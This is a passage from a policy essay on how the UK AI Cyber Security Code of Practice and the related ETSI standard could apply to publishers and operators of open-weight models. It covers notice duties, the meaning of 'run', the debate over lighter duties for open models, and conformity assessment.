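The new 11.1 gives operators a duty they don't have today, which is to look for the developer's published notices. A notice protects nobody if no operator looks for it, and only the law firm can make sure that someone at the firm does. Subscribing to a mailing list could be enough. The text lets the developer delay details that would help attackers, as long as the notice identifies the affected versions.

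Under the new 12.4, a publisher that hosts nothing has no copies to monitor but still has something to do. A common format for operators' reports would help. ETSI's *TC SAI*, the page of the committee that wrote the standard, lists two documents on a common way to describe AI incidents, and publishers could base a reporting form on them.

The five-year period in 13.2 is arbitrary. A volunteer team may not pay for a website that long, so it should be able to meet the duty by leaving the notice on a hub or in a public archive. A standard could also set a shorter period for models that few people have downloaded.

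The hardest word to define in these texts is "run". If the law firm rents a hosted copy, both the firm and the host can stop it, but perhaps only the host sees the full logs. The standard would need to define the word, for example by saying that an organisation runs a copy if it can see the inputs or stop the service. The firm and the host would then both have the duty under 12.4, and their contract would have to divide the work.

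### The arguments over lighter duties

Companies that can get lighter duties by calling a model open have a reason to stretch the term. To address this problem, *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), from the Linux Foundation's AI division, ranks models according to which components their developers release and under which licences. The ranking helps users who want to study or retrain a model, but it is safer to write most duties in a security code so that they don't depend on the label. Under the rewritten 12.4, a company that calls its hosted model open still has to monitor it, because the company runs the copy.

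Publishers of open models worry about duties designed for companies with customers. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organisations raised this concern with EU lawmakers in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). They asked for proportionate requirements and for rules that would not impose duties on developers just for putting AI components in a public repository.

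The UK consultation produced little evidence on costs. Of the 65 organisations that answered, 62% expected financial or other effects from the Code, but very few gave figures, and individuals were not asked. The UK government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That answer is reasonable for a company that runs its own model but less convincing for volunteers, who would pay for the protection while the law firm would bear the cost of an attack.

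Drafters can partly meet this concern by considering how much time and money each duty takes. Publishing hashes takes minutes, so the government had good reason to change 8.1.2 from a recommendation to a requirement after the consultation. OpenSSF, part of the Linux Foundation, offers free signing tools. Retraining a model or hiring independent testers can cost more than a volunteer team has, so "where possible" in 11.1 should expressly cover lack of money, though the team would still have to publish the warning.

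Others think lighter duties would leave the most capable models unguarded. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models might soon be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Concordia AI and Z.AI, which publishes open weights, would suspend a release if the model crossed a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities.

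These proposals are mostly about misuse, which the UK Code excludes. In January 2025, the UK government said it would place binding requirements on the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful systems. If a separate law covers those companies, the Code doesn't need a capability threshold for misuse. Without such a law, a developer could meet every provision of the Code and still publish a model that gives attackers substantial help.

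Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), by contrast, acknowledges that people can abuse openly available models but argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Outsiders with access to the weights have found problems, as Cooper and colleagues did with memorised books.

But finding a flaw doesn't fix it in copies that people already use. Outside scrutiny also works better when researchers can see the provenance log and know where to send a report. Mozilla's argument therefore supports keeping the duties on documentation (8.1 and 8.2) and vulnerability disclosure (6.4) for open models, even if drafters relax others.

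Some respondents to the Call for Views wanted the government to make the security requirements mandatory. It declined, citing wide support for its own plan. If a later government made the requirements mandatory, it would first have to replace the phrase "less applicable", because whether a developer had broken the law would then depend on that wording.

### What conformity assessment has to settle

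Conformity assessment means checking whether an organisation or product meets a standard. Some respondents asked for a certification scheme based on the Code, and the government said it was talking to the certification industry. The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that helps organisations take part in standards work, expects assessment to help spread the European Standard "without unnecessary burden".

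ETSI's specification for assessors, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. ETSI lists it among the references that aren't needed for conformance, so assessors could use another method, but most will probably follow ETSI's. In practice, the meaning of "less applicable" may depend on TS 104 216.

Its drafters first have to decide what an assessor should examine. ETSI describes the specification as a way to evaluate "AI systems", but the publisher of the legal model releases a file that becomes part of many systems. An assessor could examine the file, the publisher's working practices or a particular system that uses the file. A certificate for the file or the working practices shouldn't suggest that the law firm's research tool is secure. It should also include the hash of the assessed file, so that nobody can use the certificate to advertise a compressed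 or fine-tuned copy.

The specification also needs more results than "met" and "not met", which don't fit a monitoring duty for a publisher that runs no copies. Adding only "not applicable" would hide the difference between a duty that has lost its purpose and one that somebody else has to perform. An assessor could record four results: met, met by a substitute, not applicable to this copy, and not met. For the second and third, the report should give the fact that justifies the result and name whoever can perform the original duty. The law firm could then use the report as a list of the work it has to do itself.

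The UK's software code offers a method for judging substitutes, the NCSC's Principles Based Assurance, which breaks each principle into claims that would be true if an organisation had met it. The organisation can support a claim with whatever evidence suits its processes. Vendors can fill in a self-assessment form and share it with customers, and the government is preparing a certification scheme based on the same approach.

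For provision 11.1, one claim could be that an operator unknown to the developer can learn of a security update within a week. The API company would have no unknown operators. The publisher of the legal model could show that a test message reached a new subscriber to its mailing list. Both could satisfy the same provision without an exemption for open models. But this method requires assessors to judge different kinds of evidence, so two of them may still disagree.

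NCSC's slide deck *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes the standard's requirements as "reasonable/proportionate" and gives this as a reason for the industry's support. Whether the requirements are reasonable and proportionate for volunteers depends largely on the cost of an assessment. If each release needed a paid audit, few volunteer teams would seek one. A self-assessment with published evidence would be much cheaper, and operators could check parts of it by verifying the signature or testing the contact address.

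Finally, a standard could specify how long an assessment result stays valid. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for assessing AI systems continuously and automatically, because one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. This suits the API company, which may change its model every month. A published file needs a new assessment only when new attack methods appear.

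The publisher's download page can change at any time. An automatic daily check could fetch the file, verify its signature and raise an alarm if somebody has replaced it. It could also confirm that the security notices are still online. These checks need no access to anyone else's copy and cost very little to run, so they would suit a volunteer team better than an annual audit.
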